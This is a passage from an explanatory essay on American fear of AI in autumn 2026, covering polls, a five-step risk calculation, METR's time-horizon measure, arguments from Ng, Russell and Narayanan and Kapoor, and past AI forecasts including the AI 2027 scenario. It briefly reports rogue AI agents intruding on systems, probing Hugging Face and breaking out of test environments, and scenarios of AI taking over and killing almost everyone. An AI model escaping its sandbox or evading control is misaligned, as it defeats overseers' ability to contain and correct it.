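The four results measure different attitudes. A person could tell Quinnipiac that they are somewhat concerned and tell Politico's pollsters that the risk is small. Someone who fears only for their job could say that AI is developing too fast. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) quotes Politico's description of the 63% as seeing a "real possibility" that AI could destroy humanity. But that figure combines the 26% of respondents who called the risk moderate, the 20% who called it significant and the 17% who called the destruction of humanity almost certain.

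Asked to choose in the Politico poll, 48% said that AI is "good enough" and that companies should pause development to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted development to continue because of the benefits. Those who chose a pause were probably worried mainly about future AI, since a pause would leave the faults in today's products in place. However, the wording may have led them to that answer, because it paired the pause with praise for existing AI.

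In interviews, people combined several kinds of fear. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from Minnesota, told the Associated Press he could picture self-driving trucks running day and night on Interstate 35. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) also quotes him on *The Terminator* and on AI in general ("It's going to evolve"). For someone like him, the AP-NORC question about speed would record only whether he thinks development is too fast, about right or too slow.

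### Ability, warnings or party

It is hard to show that fear rose that autumn, because most of the September questions have no earlier result with the same wording. The 63% in the Politico poll can't be compared directly with the 53% who told Yahoo/YouGov in October 2025 that AI would likely destroy humanity, because a moderate risk is a much weaker claim than a likely outcome. However, YouGov describes Americans' concerns as rising quickly, and its *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reports a similar change in Britain after the week of warnings.

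Quinnipiac repeated one question from its March poll in September, when 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 55% in March. Any fear caused by September's news did not make people more pessimistic about AI in their own lives. This is reasonable, because a rogue agent at an AI company is little evidence of whether a chatbot will help with everyday tasks. Fear of future AI can therefore grow without people becoming more negative about the technology in general.

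Some of the caution in the September polls predated the news. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a December 2025 Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters already favoured a careful approach over rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. The 86% who told Quinnipiac that AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards, even if that slows them down, may have held that view for years.

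If fear did rise, it is hard to tell whether people were responding to what AI had shown it could do or to warnings about it. The agents' intrusions were real demonstrations of ability, so someone who became afraid after reading about them was responding to present AI. But the Hugging Face probing, which happened by mid-July, could frighten people only once they had heard about it, and the public learns of both incidents and warnings through the news, usually in the same week and often in the same article. Quinnipiac's announcement combines the two in its opening phrase, "recent warnings about rogue AI agents".

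When Quinnipiac asked respondents which concerned them more, 52% chose people who use AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents that act on their own. This is weak evidence that the agents were not the main cause of alarm, since we might otherwise expect autonomous AI to have become the leading fear. Without an earlier result, we can't tell whether the 33% had grown.

The warnings probably influenced the public more than the reputations of the people who gave them would suggest. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, but in the Politico poll, about half thought that leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, and 26% called it marketing. People may discount an executive's praise for a product but still take notice when the same executive asks to slow down. A resignation is even more persuasive, because the person has given up a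 salary to make the point.

Party cues explain some of the differences between people, but not most of the alarm. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. The gap was narrower in the Politico poll, where 70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 60% of Trump's saw at least a moderate risk to humanity. Trump had already dismissed the danger, so if people simply adopted their party leader's view, far fewer of his voters would have seen that much risk. Most voters also consider both the administration and Congress too relaxed about AI's risks, according to a Reuters/Ipsos poll reported in Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026).

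Party seems to matter most when the question involves a tradeoff. Politico's respondents were divided over whether to slow down if the United States might fall behind, and Trump's voters were especially likely to want to keep the lead. Republicans can hold that view even if they think AI is dangerous, because they may think a Chinese lead would be worse.

The September events came too late to have caused the reversal between Democrats and Republicans that Rutgers had measured by August, the rise in young adults' concern that Pew had recorded by June, or the spring increase in people who expected AI to do them more harm than good. The order of events is much weaker evidence about the autumn itself, because every September poll in the table began after Coxon's resignation and at least some of the incidents. To measure the events' effect, pollsters would have had to interview the same people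 in August and again in late September, and ask which of the news they had heard.

In a discussion published by The Argument, Kobe Yank-Jacobs had wondered what would make voters care more about AI, and said, "What I worry about is the answer to that question is a crisis." September was a small test of that idea, and its lasting effect is still unclear. Roser's comparison was published in mid-November, but its data on the balance of concern and excitement come from Pew's June survey, so it can't show whether that balance changed in the autumn. After the warnings of 2023, concern about extinction seems to have faded within two years. Warnings will look like the better explanation for the rise if concern fades again while agents become more capable, but the case that AI's abilities are driving it will be stronger if concern keeps growing after the headlines stop.

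## When it is reasonable to fear what AI may become

Even if headlines caused much of the fear that pollsters recorded in autumn 2026, the fear could still be reasonable. That depends on an inference many people make loosely, that AI has improved quickly and will therefore become dangerous. Spelled out, the inference has five steps:

1. A measured trend in AI's abilities continues.
2. The measure reflects what AI can do in real life.
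3. An ability that could cause great harm lies further along the same path.
4. Someone uses that ability to do harm, or an AI does so by itself.
5. Defences do not arrive in time.

The first three steps give the chance that AI has the dangerous ability by some date, and the last two give the chance of harm once it does. Multiplying both by how bad the harm would be gives the expected harm:

risk = P(ability by a date) × P(harm given the ability) × severity

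P stands for probability, and each step's probability assumes that the earlier steps hold. The table gives three imaginary people's estimates for 2035. The harm they have in mind would kill eight million people, about one in a thousand of the world's population.

| | Doubtful | Undecided | Alarmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Trend continues | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| 2. Measure reflects real ability | 30% | 60% | 90% |
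| 3. Dangerous ability lies on the path | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| P(ability by 2035) | 3% | 21% | 65% |
| 4. Someone, or an AI, uses it to do harm | 20% | 40% | 70% |
| 5. Defences come too late | 20% | 50% | 70% |
| P(harm given the ability) | 4% | 20% | 49% |
| Chance of the catastrophe | 0.12% | 4.2% | 32% |
| Expected deaths | 9,600 | 336,000 | 2.5 million |

Neither the doubtful person nor the alarmed person treats any step as impossible or certain. Their estimates for each step differ by no more than a factor of four, but their totals differ by a factor of more than 260. Lowering the estimate for any one step lowers the total in proportion, so if the undecided person learns something that halves their confidence in the measure, the chance of catastrophe also halves, to 2.1%.

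Multiplying can also make the risk look too small, because AI might gain the dangerous ability in a way that the trend does not capture. Suppose the undecided person gives this a 10% chance if any of the first three steps fails. P(ability) then rises from 21% to about 29%, and the chance of catastrophe rises to 5.8%.

The estimate for step 3 depends on which ability a person has in mind. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the fundamental danger is the power superintelligence would give people, and how much easier it would make dangerous technologies to create. Nielsen also argues that many people dismiss existential risk because they find a rogue superintelligence implausible. But an AI that helps someone design a weapon doesn't need goals of its own, so a person can doubt that AI will rebel and still give step 3 a high estimate.

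Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne discuss "survival stories", ways humanity might survive advanced AI. In the alignment story, AI becomes extremely powerful but does not destroy humanity, because people manage to give it human values. The philosophers doubt this story, partly because they expect AIs to form goals that conflict with ours. But humanity survives if even one of these stories is true, so anyone who is nearly sure of catastrophe has to reject all of them.

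### METR's time horizon

For step 1, people most often point to the time horizon, a measure by the nonprofit METR. It is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes an average of their successful times. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results, which in simplified form is:

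p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p(t) is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The horizon, h, is the task length at which the agent has a 50% chance of success. With a horizon of two hours and β = 1, the agent would have an 80% chance on a half-hour task and a 20% chance on an eight-hour one.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. An agent with this horizon also doesn't have an even chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

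#### The latest value and how fast it doubles

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the time horizon of recent models such as GPT-6 Astra had reached about a working week and was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. That doubling time, about 110 days, is within the range METR published in January 2026. METR's estimates depend on the starting year, and *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) gives 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

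A forecast depends heavily on the rate chosen. If we start from 40 hours, doubling every 3.6 months gives about 400 hours after one year and 4,000 after two, which is two years of full-time work. Doubling every 196 days gives about 145 hours after one year and 530 after two, or roughly three months of work.

The longest horizons are also the hardest to measure. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR estimated a 12-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few tasks that long, and it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks it expected to take eight hours or more. The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes much longer tasks, but most of the human completion times for these tasks are also estimates.

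Errors in the human completion times seem to affect the level of the horizon more than its growth. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while the horizons could be 2.3 times too high or too low. An error that large would put a 40-hour horizon anywhere between 17 and 92 hours. At the current rate, the horizon grows by a factor of 2.3 in little more than four months. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, a possible bias that remains untested.

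Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for the AIs. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. METR estimates the original GPT-4's time horizon at under four minutes, so some of the growth since 2023 was less impressive than it looks on the chart. But the similar difficulty of these short tasks can't explain the later rise from five hours to a week.

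Companies might also raise their scores without making AI more useful in general. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the topics of METR's tasks are public, so a laboratory could train for them, even by accident. It also criticizes the sweeping conclusions people drew in 2025 from just 14 tasks.

#### What the horizon leaves out

Step 2 is harder to defend than step 1. METR's tasks come with clear instructions, and a program can usually check the result. METR likens the people it times to new hires or freelancers, who know little about the project, so an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do what a professional does in a normal working day. Most jobs also involve working with other people and pursuing goals that no program can score. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, though at different levels. AI succeeded much less often when METR judged its work as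 a whole.

The November update tested judgment directly. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving at judgment tasks too, though METR has too few of these tasks to measure how fast. Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while a year earlier every model had been clearly below it.

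Data from inside AI companies suggest that AI can handle only much shorter tasks in real work than METR's chart indicates. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) looked at tasks that staff at OpenAI and Google give to AI, and found that it succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Naam had to infer those estimates from the models' scores on a combined index of benchmarks, and acknowledges other objections, such as that some of the real tasks may have been impossible.

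A gap of this size would delay the danger more than rule it out. If AI always lagged by a factor of 40 on real work, it would be a little over five doublings behind, or 19 months at the current rate. But Naam argues that the gap has been widening since June. If so, AI is improving at real work more slowly than the chart shows, and the delay could be many years.

### When preparation takes longer than the warning

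People often wait for proof before they worry, which is sensible if they can deal with a problem as quickly as it appears. Waiting is much riskier if preparation takes years and the proof would come only when the danger does. If preparing for a dangerous AI ability takes ten years, for example, people who start less than ten years before it arrives will be caught unprepared.

To see how waiting to prepare for an AI ability affects the risk of catastrophe, suppose preparation takes six years. Assume the ability has a 10% chance of arriving in two years, 20% in five, 30% in ten, 25% in twenty, and a 15% chance of never arriving. Assume also that, if it arrives, it has a 20% chance of leading to catastrophe if people are unprepared and a 2% chance if they are prepared.

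| Preparation starts | Ready in | Chance that the ability comes first | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 6 years | 30% | 7.1% |
| In five years | 11 years | 60% | 12.5% |
| When the ability arrives | Too late | 85% | 17% |

The last column for an immediate start is 30% × 20% plus 55% × 2%. Starting now instead of in five years lowers the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, so it is worthwhile if the extra cost is less than 5.4% of the loss from a catastrophe.

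The most likely date in this example is ten years away. Someone who knew that date could wait four years and still be ready in time. Waiting is risky because the date is uncertain, and most of the expected harm comes from the chance that it is early. When preparation is slow, uncertainty about AI's future can be a reason to start sooner, though many people treat it as a reason to put off worrying.

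This is an argument for early action, and it supports early fear only insofar as fear gets people to act. It gives no reason for fear to an official who would write the safety rules on time without it.

### Overpopulation on Mars

In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, compared worrying about evil AI with worrying about overpopulation on Mars. *Ng Discovers that Mars is Suddenly Overpopulated* (2023) gives the fuller remark, in which Ng allowed that there "could be a race of killer robots in the far future". The comparison is persuasive because planning today for a crowded Mars would probably be wasted effort. We don't know how people would live there, and the planners could be solving problems that exist now.

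Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) that when to start worrying about a problem depends on how long it will take to solve as well as when it will arrive. If astronomers found an asteroid due to hit Earth in 50 years, nobody would call it too early to start work. Russell also thought Ng had chosen the wrong comparison, because companies were already spending heavily to make AI more capable. He thought their work was more like planning to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

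Russell's reply didn't depend on superintelligence being close. In 2019 he said it would probably arrive within his children's lifetime, with a timeline of about eighty years (Mitchell, 2022). He had been warning about it since at least 2014, when he, Stephen Hawking and Max Tegmark wrote of AI "out-manipulating human leaders" (Brookings, *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*).

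The reply is less convincing on wasted effort, because astronomers know how asteroids move, whereas in 2015 nobody knew what a dangerous AI would look like. In the worked example, if preparation that starts now has only an even chance of working, while preparation that starts in five years is sure to work, the chance of catastrophe is about 12% either way. Starting early would then have almost no advantage, unless people could correct their early mistakes along the way.

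That part of Ng's case has weakened since 2015, because researchers can now test their ideas on AI agents that have broken out of test environments. Ng also became more cautious, at least in tone. In his 2023 letter *Existential risk?*, he still doubted that AI could cause extinction, but said he felt an ethical responsibility to keep an open mind and would talk to people who took the risk seriously.

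### The first-step fallacy

Step 3 assumes that today's progress leads towards the dangerous ability. Long before chatbots, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus objected to this kind of assumption as the "first-step fallacy", a term that Mind Matters (2021) traces to Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. The fallacy is to believe that researchers have been "inching along a continuum" towards AI ever since they wrote their first programs. Dreyfus's brother Stuart compared it to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon. The monkey can't reach the moon by climbing, even though it gets closer and a chart of its height would rise.

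The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell revived the objection in a 2021 paper about why AI keeps proving harder than people expect. The Decoder's *The four big misconceptions of AI research* summarises the paper. People called the chess computer Deep Blue the first step in an AI revolution, and later GPT-3 a step towards general intelligence. Mitchell thinks the field has swung between high hopes and disappointment partly because nobody understands intelligence well enough to know which achievements are steps towards it.

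Some readers agreed that the fallacy was real but denied that GPT-3 was an example of it. *Review of "Why AI is Harder Than We Think"* argues that GPT-3 was already slightly general, while a chess program is almost entirely narrow. Another reply, *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, stresses that GPT-3 could learn a new task from a few examples, which Deep Blue could not do. Mitchell had also noted that things people find hard, such as chess, can be easy for machines. The reply suggests that, if so, mathematics and physics might turn out to be easy too. AI's proofs in 2026 bear this out for mathematics.

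The same models now write software, prove theorems and answer legal questions, so Deep Blue is no longer a good comparison. The fallacy could still apply to judgment. Developers train models by rewarding success, which works best when a program can check the answer, but it may take years to learn whether a line of research was a good choice. Someone who sees AI improve at checkable tasks and concludes that it will soon run a company or outwit a government may be mistaking that improvement for progress in judgment.

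That would lower the estimate for step 3, but not close to zero, because the models' judgment has improved a little in the past year. Some dangerous abilities also have clear results that can be checked, such as whether a program has broken into a computer.

### Growth that levels off

Nothing doubles forever. Bacteria in a dish multiply until they run out of food, and AI could run short of chips, electricity, data or ideas. A curve of this kind looks like an S:

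f(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

L is the ceiling, k is the early growth rate and m is the date when growth is fastest. Long before m, the formula is almost the same as L·e^(−km) × e^(kt), which is plain exponential growth. We can therefore estimate k from early data, but not L and m separately, because a ceiling eight times as high with m three doublings later would fit the data equally well. At the current rate, three doublings take about eleven months, so a curve that levels off at a month-long task and one that levels off at an eight-month task would have looked the same until recently.

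METR gives this as a reason not to fit an S-curve, and adds that it has seen no sign of growth slowing down. That is weak evidence that no slowdown is coming, because an S-curve looks exponential until fairly near its midpoint. The objection that growth must eventually stop has a similar weakness. It is almost certainly true, but it is reassuring only if growth stops before AI gains the dangerous ability. Anyone who relies on it needs a reason to expect a ceiling that low.

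*METR Time Horizons*, a forecast from early 2026, predicts that growth in time horizons will fall back in 2026 or 2027. It estimates that reinforcement learning, in which models learn from trial and reward, had raised growth from threefold a year before 2024 to about tenfold. Once companies devote a sizeable share of their computing power to reinforcement learning, they can no longer increase that share as quickly, so growth should slow. The slowdown had not appeared by November 2026, when horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, which is still about tenfold a year.

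AI could also speed up its own development. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to this summary, AI abilities were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times. It also reports that AI was probably responsible for most of the speed-up and that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop it going further. If such gains compound, a simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026).

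Outsiders can't check much of this. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of what METR saw was open to several interpretations. A reader who accepts the doubling is therefore largely trusting METR's judgment. Anyone who concludes from the doubling that superintelligence will arrive within a year must also assume that each speed-up makes the next one possible, which a single doubling can't show.

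### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) accept that AI may change the world as much as electricity did. Thompson (2026) points out in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that they never called it boring or unimportant. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species, which both utopian and gloomy forecasts share. They use "normal technology" to describe today's AI, to predict what AI will be like in the foreseeable future, and to recommend how to treat it.

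The prediction rests on the difference between capability and diffusion. Jotwell explains their three stages with a legal example. Building a better language model is invention, turning it into a research tool for lawyers is innovation, and getting law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion. On their account, most progress in generative AI so far has been invention. The later stages take time because products must be reliable, staff must learn new habits and firms must answer for mistakes. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on the paper, Narayanan stresses the "big gap between models and products" and says testing a model doesn't show whether products built on it are useful.

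If they are right, step 5 is the weakest step in the argument for fear. The worst harms would arrive over decades, and governments, courts and companies would have time to adapt, as they did with cars and electricity. The preparation-time argument would also be much weaker, because there would be more warning time than we need to prepare.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't treat every disappointing product as support for their view. When interest in their essay surged after the release of GPT-5 in 2025, they called the surge "strange" in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* and asked how good people's evidence could have been if one product changed their minds. They also described their own view and the superintelligence view as worldviews that seem obviously true to those who hold them. In November 2026 Kapoor welcomed METR's more open-ended tests and told MIT Technology Review he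 was not surprised that models fell short on them.

The essay's critics have replied at length. *AI is not normal technology* (2026) suggests that the essay stays popular mainly because people want it to be true. Even if so, that wouldn't be evidence against the essay's argument. A commenter notes that the reply overlaps heavily with an earlier one by the blogger Scott Alexander.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that AI will spread slowly is a good reason to be less afraid of sudden mass unemployment, but a weaker reason to be less afraid of an attack or a loss of control. Slow adoption protects people only from harms that depend on wide adoption. An insurer may take years to replace its clerks, but a criminal can use AI to break into computers without waiting for a legal department's approval. The companies that build AI also start using it at once. If METR is right about Anthropic, AI can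 speed up AI research while most of the economy has barely adopted it. And a model that escapes its test environment causes trouble before anyone has bought it.

### Tiny probabilities of vast harms

When risk is calculated as probability times severity, a large enough severity can make almost anything look urgent. Philosophers illustrate this with Pascal's mugging, in which an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and threatens to use magic to kill an enormous number of people if you refuse. You think the threat is almost certainly empty, but however small a chance you give it, the stranger can name enough victims for the expected harm to exceed the value of your wallet.

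Some arguments about AI multiply a tiny change in probability by an enormous number of lives. Suppose that extinction would prevent 10¹⁶ future lives. Lowering its probability by one in a billion would then be worth ten million lives, more than almost any charity could save. But nobody can tell whether a given action lowers that probability by one in a billion or raises it by the same amount, so the calculation's precise answer is unfounded.

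The usual reply is that the probabilities are not tiny. The median AI researcher in the 2023 survey put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster at 5%, and people insure their homes against fires that are much less likely. The argument also works without counting future generations. A 0.1% chance of killing everyone alive today is an expected loss of about eight million lives.

In a "Pascal's mugging", a possible loss is so large that even a tiny probability of it seems to justify action. Fear of AI is not open to this objection when people have reasons for putting the risk of catastrophe at 1% or 5%. The objection still applies to someone who finds every step towards catastrophe far-fetched and is worried only because the outcome would be so terrible. A practical check is to leave out future generations and use only probabilities that one could defend to a sceptic. If the danger still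 seems worth acting on, the argument does not rely on multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss.

### Can it be fitting to fear what is only possible?

On the account of emotion introduced earlier, fear is fitting when there is danger, meaning a probability of harm, so it can be fitting even if the harm has not happened. The philosopher Robert Gordon even argued that a person can fear that something will happen only if they don't know whether it will. Someone who falls from a roof and is certain to hit the ground may feel terror, but they no longer fear that they *might* fall.

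Superintelligence does not exist and may never exist, which makes it harder to judge whether fearing it is reasonable. People who live below a cracked dam can reasonably fear a flood that hasn't happened, because the crack makes one likelier. Similarly, well-funded companies are trying to build superintelligence and are making rapid progress on at least some of the abilities it would need. Hostile aliens are also possible, but a fear of them has no such basis in the present.

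Fear of superintelligence could be reasonable even if superintelligence turns out to be impossible to build. If danger requires a real chance of harm, the fear would not have been fitting, because there was no danger. But people's evidence could still have warranted it, just as it can be reasonable to leave a building because of a false alarm. People in 2026 can't know whether superintelligence can be built, so they can only ask whether their evidence warrants fear.

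A fear can be of the right kind and still too strong. The philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson distinguish an emotion's shape from its size. Fear of AI has the right shape if AI is dangerous, and the right size if it is about as strong as the danger merits. Its strength can't match the danger exactly, because the chances of catastrophe in the first table differ by a factor of 260, and nobody can be 260 times as afraid as someone else. The experiments with electric shocks also suggest that fear hardly responds to probability once people believe the harm is possible.

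One way to judge whether a fear is reasonable is to check whether it responds to evidence. A programmer who becomes more anxious on reading that AI's time horizon has doubled should become somewhat less anxious on reading that this measure may overstate ability at real work by a factor of 40. If only the bad news affects the programmer, the fear is out of proportion to the evidence, even if the danger is real. People who are reassured by every disappointing product but unmoved by every impressive one make the same mistake.

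Extreme confidence is hard to justify either way. Someone who relies on the five steps would need to be about 98% sure of each to be 90% sure of catastrophe by a given date, and the data on real work and judgment leave much more doubt than that about step 2 alone. Having no concern at all would require thinking at least one step is close to impossible, and none of the objections is that strong. Even Ng, who compared the danger to overpopulation on Mars, thought that killer robots might exist one day.

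## How earlier projections of AI turned out

Since the 1950s, people have predicted what AI would do by specific dates, so we can check whether looking beyond the systems of their day misled them. The most famous early forecasts of AI's abilities were wrong by decades, but since 2021 skilled forecasters have more often underestimated its progress. Harm is harder to forecast because it depends on both when AI gains an ability and how people use it.

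### Abilities that came late

Four well-known forecasts promised too much too soon.

| Forecaster | Date | Claim | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon | 1965 | Machines will be able to do any work a person can | 1985 | Wrong, and still not true in 2026 |
| Marvin Minsky | 1970 | A machine will have the general intelligence of an average person | 1973 to 1978 | Wrong |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 2016 | AI will do better than radiologists, so people should stop training them | 2021, or possibly 2026 | AI beat radiologists at some tasks, but hospitals hired more of them |
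| Elon Musk | 2016 | A Tesla will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York | End of 2017 | Missed |

Simon and Minsky were founders of AI research, and Simon had helped write programs that proved theorems in logic. They treated success on small, well-defined problems as progress towards general intelligence, a mistake Dreyfus called the first-step fallacy. Minsky's forecast comes from an interview in *Life* magazine, and he later said he had been misquoted.

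Hinton's forecast made claims about both AI's ability and radiologists' jobs. The claim about ability was partly right. In 2020 Scott McKinney and colleagues reported in *Nature* that an AI system had read mammograms more accurately than six radiologists. But radiologists also advise other doctors and talk to patients. By 2025 the Mayo Clinic employed 55% more of them than in 2016, according to the *New York Times*. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

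Driverless cars now carry passengers in several American cities, but they have spread slowly. In the last quarter of 2024 they provided about 0.27% of US ride-hailing trips, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Experts on the institute's panel expected 7.3% in 2027. Dan Mayland, the superforecaster in the title, expected 2.2%, which assumes the 2024 share doubles every year. Mayland says AI's abilities grow faster than they are put to use, because each new city brings its own regulations.

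### Abilities that came early

In the 2020s, researchers began to collect forecasts systematically. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought together 169 experts and superforecasters, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the tournament's first results. Around the start of 2025, AI Digest asked 421 people to predict that year's AI progress, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their answers with what happened. The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a standing panel, LEAP, whose *Wave 2* (2025) includes forecasts about mathematics.

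| Forecasters | Date | Claim | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament | 2022 | 2.3% (superforecasters) or 8.6% (experts) chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2025 | Reached in July 2025 |
| AI Digest survey | Start of 2025 | 88% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software | End of 2025 | 80.9% |
| AI Digest survey | Start of 2025 | 62% on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges | End of 2025 | 82% |
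| AI Digest survey | Start of 2025 | 40% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | End of 2025 | 40.7% |
| LEAP experts | August to September 2025 | 10% chance that AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem | 2027 | Riemann hypothesis proved with AI in November 2026, too late for official recognition by the deadline |

A single event that forecasters gave a 2.3% chance proves little, since about one in 43 such events should happen. But the tournament's participants also underestimated AI's scores on three other tests, of competition mathematics, exam questions and reading comprehension. Superforecasters had given the four outcomes an average chance of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. The four results aren't independent, because one unexpected advance could improve them all.

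The same people were too optimistic about clean energy, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. The median superforecaster predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50.

Forecasts were also too low in an earlier contest, which the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt set up in 2021. The median forecast for the best score on a set of competition mathematics problems in mid-2022 was about 13%, and the actual score was 50%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that superforecasters made the largest errors and that their forecasts were still too low in the second year, when machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved. Knowledge of the subject seems to have helped the researchers, although it had not helped Simon.

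By 2025 the forecasts were much closer. Two of the five benchmark predictions in the AI Digest survey were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. The forecasters were unusually worried about AI. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction. Their fear of future AI had evidently not led them to exaggerate its progress over the next year. However, participants who expected such machines later did about as well, so we can't judge whose long-term view is right from their accuracy over a year.

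#### The Millennium Prize Problems

The forecasts about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematics questions that each carry a million-dollar prize, show how badly people could misjudge an ability shortly before AI acquired it. Doubtful panellists told LEAP that AI would need entirely new architectures, or that it could not do this kind of creative mathematics at all. One cited the president of the institute that awards the prizes, who had said in June 2025 that we were "very far away" from AI having anything serious to say about the problems. Several pointed out that models solved fewer than 10% of the hardest FrontierMath questions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on those questions.

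But the 10% reflected the question's rules as well as an underestimate of AI. A problem counted as solved only once the institute recognised the solution, which takes at least two years from publication, so a proof published in November 2026 can't meet a 2027 deadline. Mayland had noticed the rule and gave only a 2% chance for 2027 but 40% for 2030, about twice the typical expert's figure. Some of the other low forecasts were therefore low because of the recognition delay, and we can't tell how many.

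#### Progress faster than the trend

People who extended the 2024 trend would also have expected too little progress. Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale, has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. That month, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. Models without this kind of reasoning improved by only 6 points a year.

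The best non-reasoning model of September 2024 scored about 133. At 6 points a year, the record would have reached about 146 by November 2026, but OpenAI's o3 passed that score in April 2025. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, according to that month's issue of *The Epoch Brief*. Even the faster trend implied about 167 by then, so Fable 5.2 was about half a year ahead of that trend.

The Remote Labor Index rose more abruptly, from 2.5% in October 2025 to 41.3% thirteen months later. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports scores of about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so much of the rise came with a single model.

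AI models can score highly without being able to replace an employee. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a test of six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index, met the standard the organisation expects of its employees.

### The AI 2027 scenario

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*. In this scenario, AI takes over coding and then AI research, and becomes superintelligent during 2027. In one of its two endings, AI kills almost everyone. The scenario is useful as a test because it contains dated, measurable predictions about the months before any catastrophe.

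The AI Futures Project has graded its AI 2027 scenario twice. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on the measurable predictions was about 65% of the predicted pace, so changes the scenario placed 13 months away would take 20 months. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the pace at 70–90%. At 75%, AI would be able to take over coding at the leading company in mid-2027.

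| Prediction | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified | Mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's revenue reaches $18 billion a year | End of 2025 | About $20 billion |
| OpenAI is worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| The leading company is 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | Late 2025 | 0 to 2 months |
| China consolidates its AI projects | Mid-2026 | No sign of it by August 2026 |

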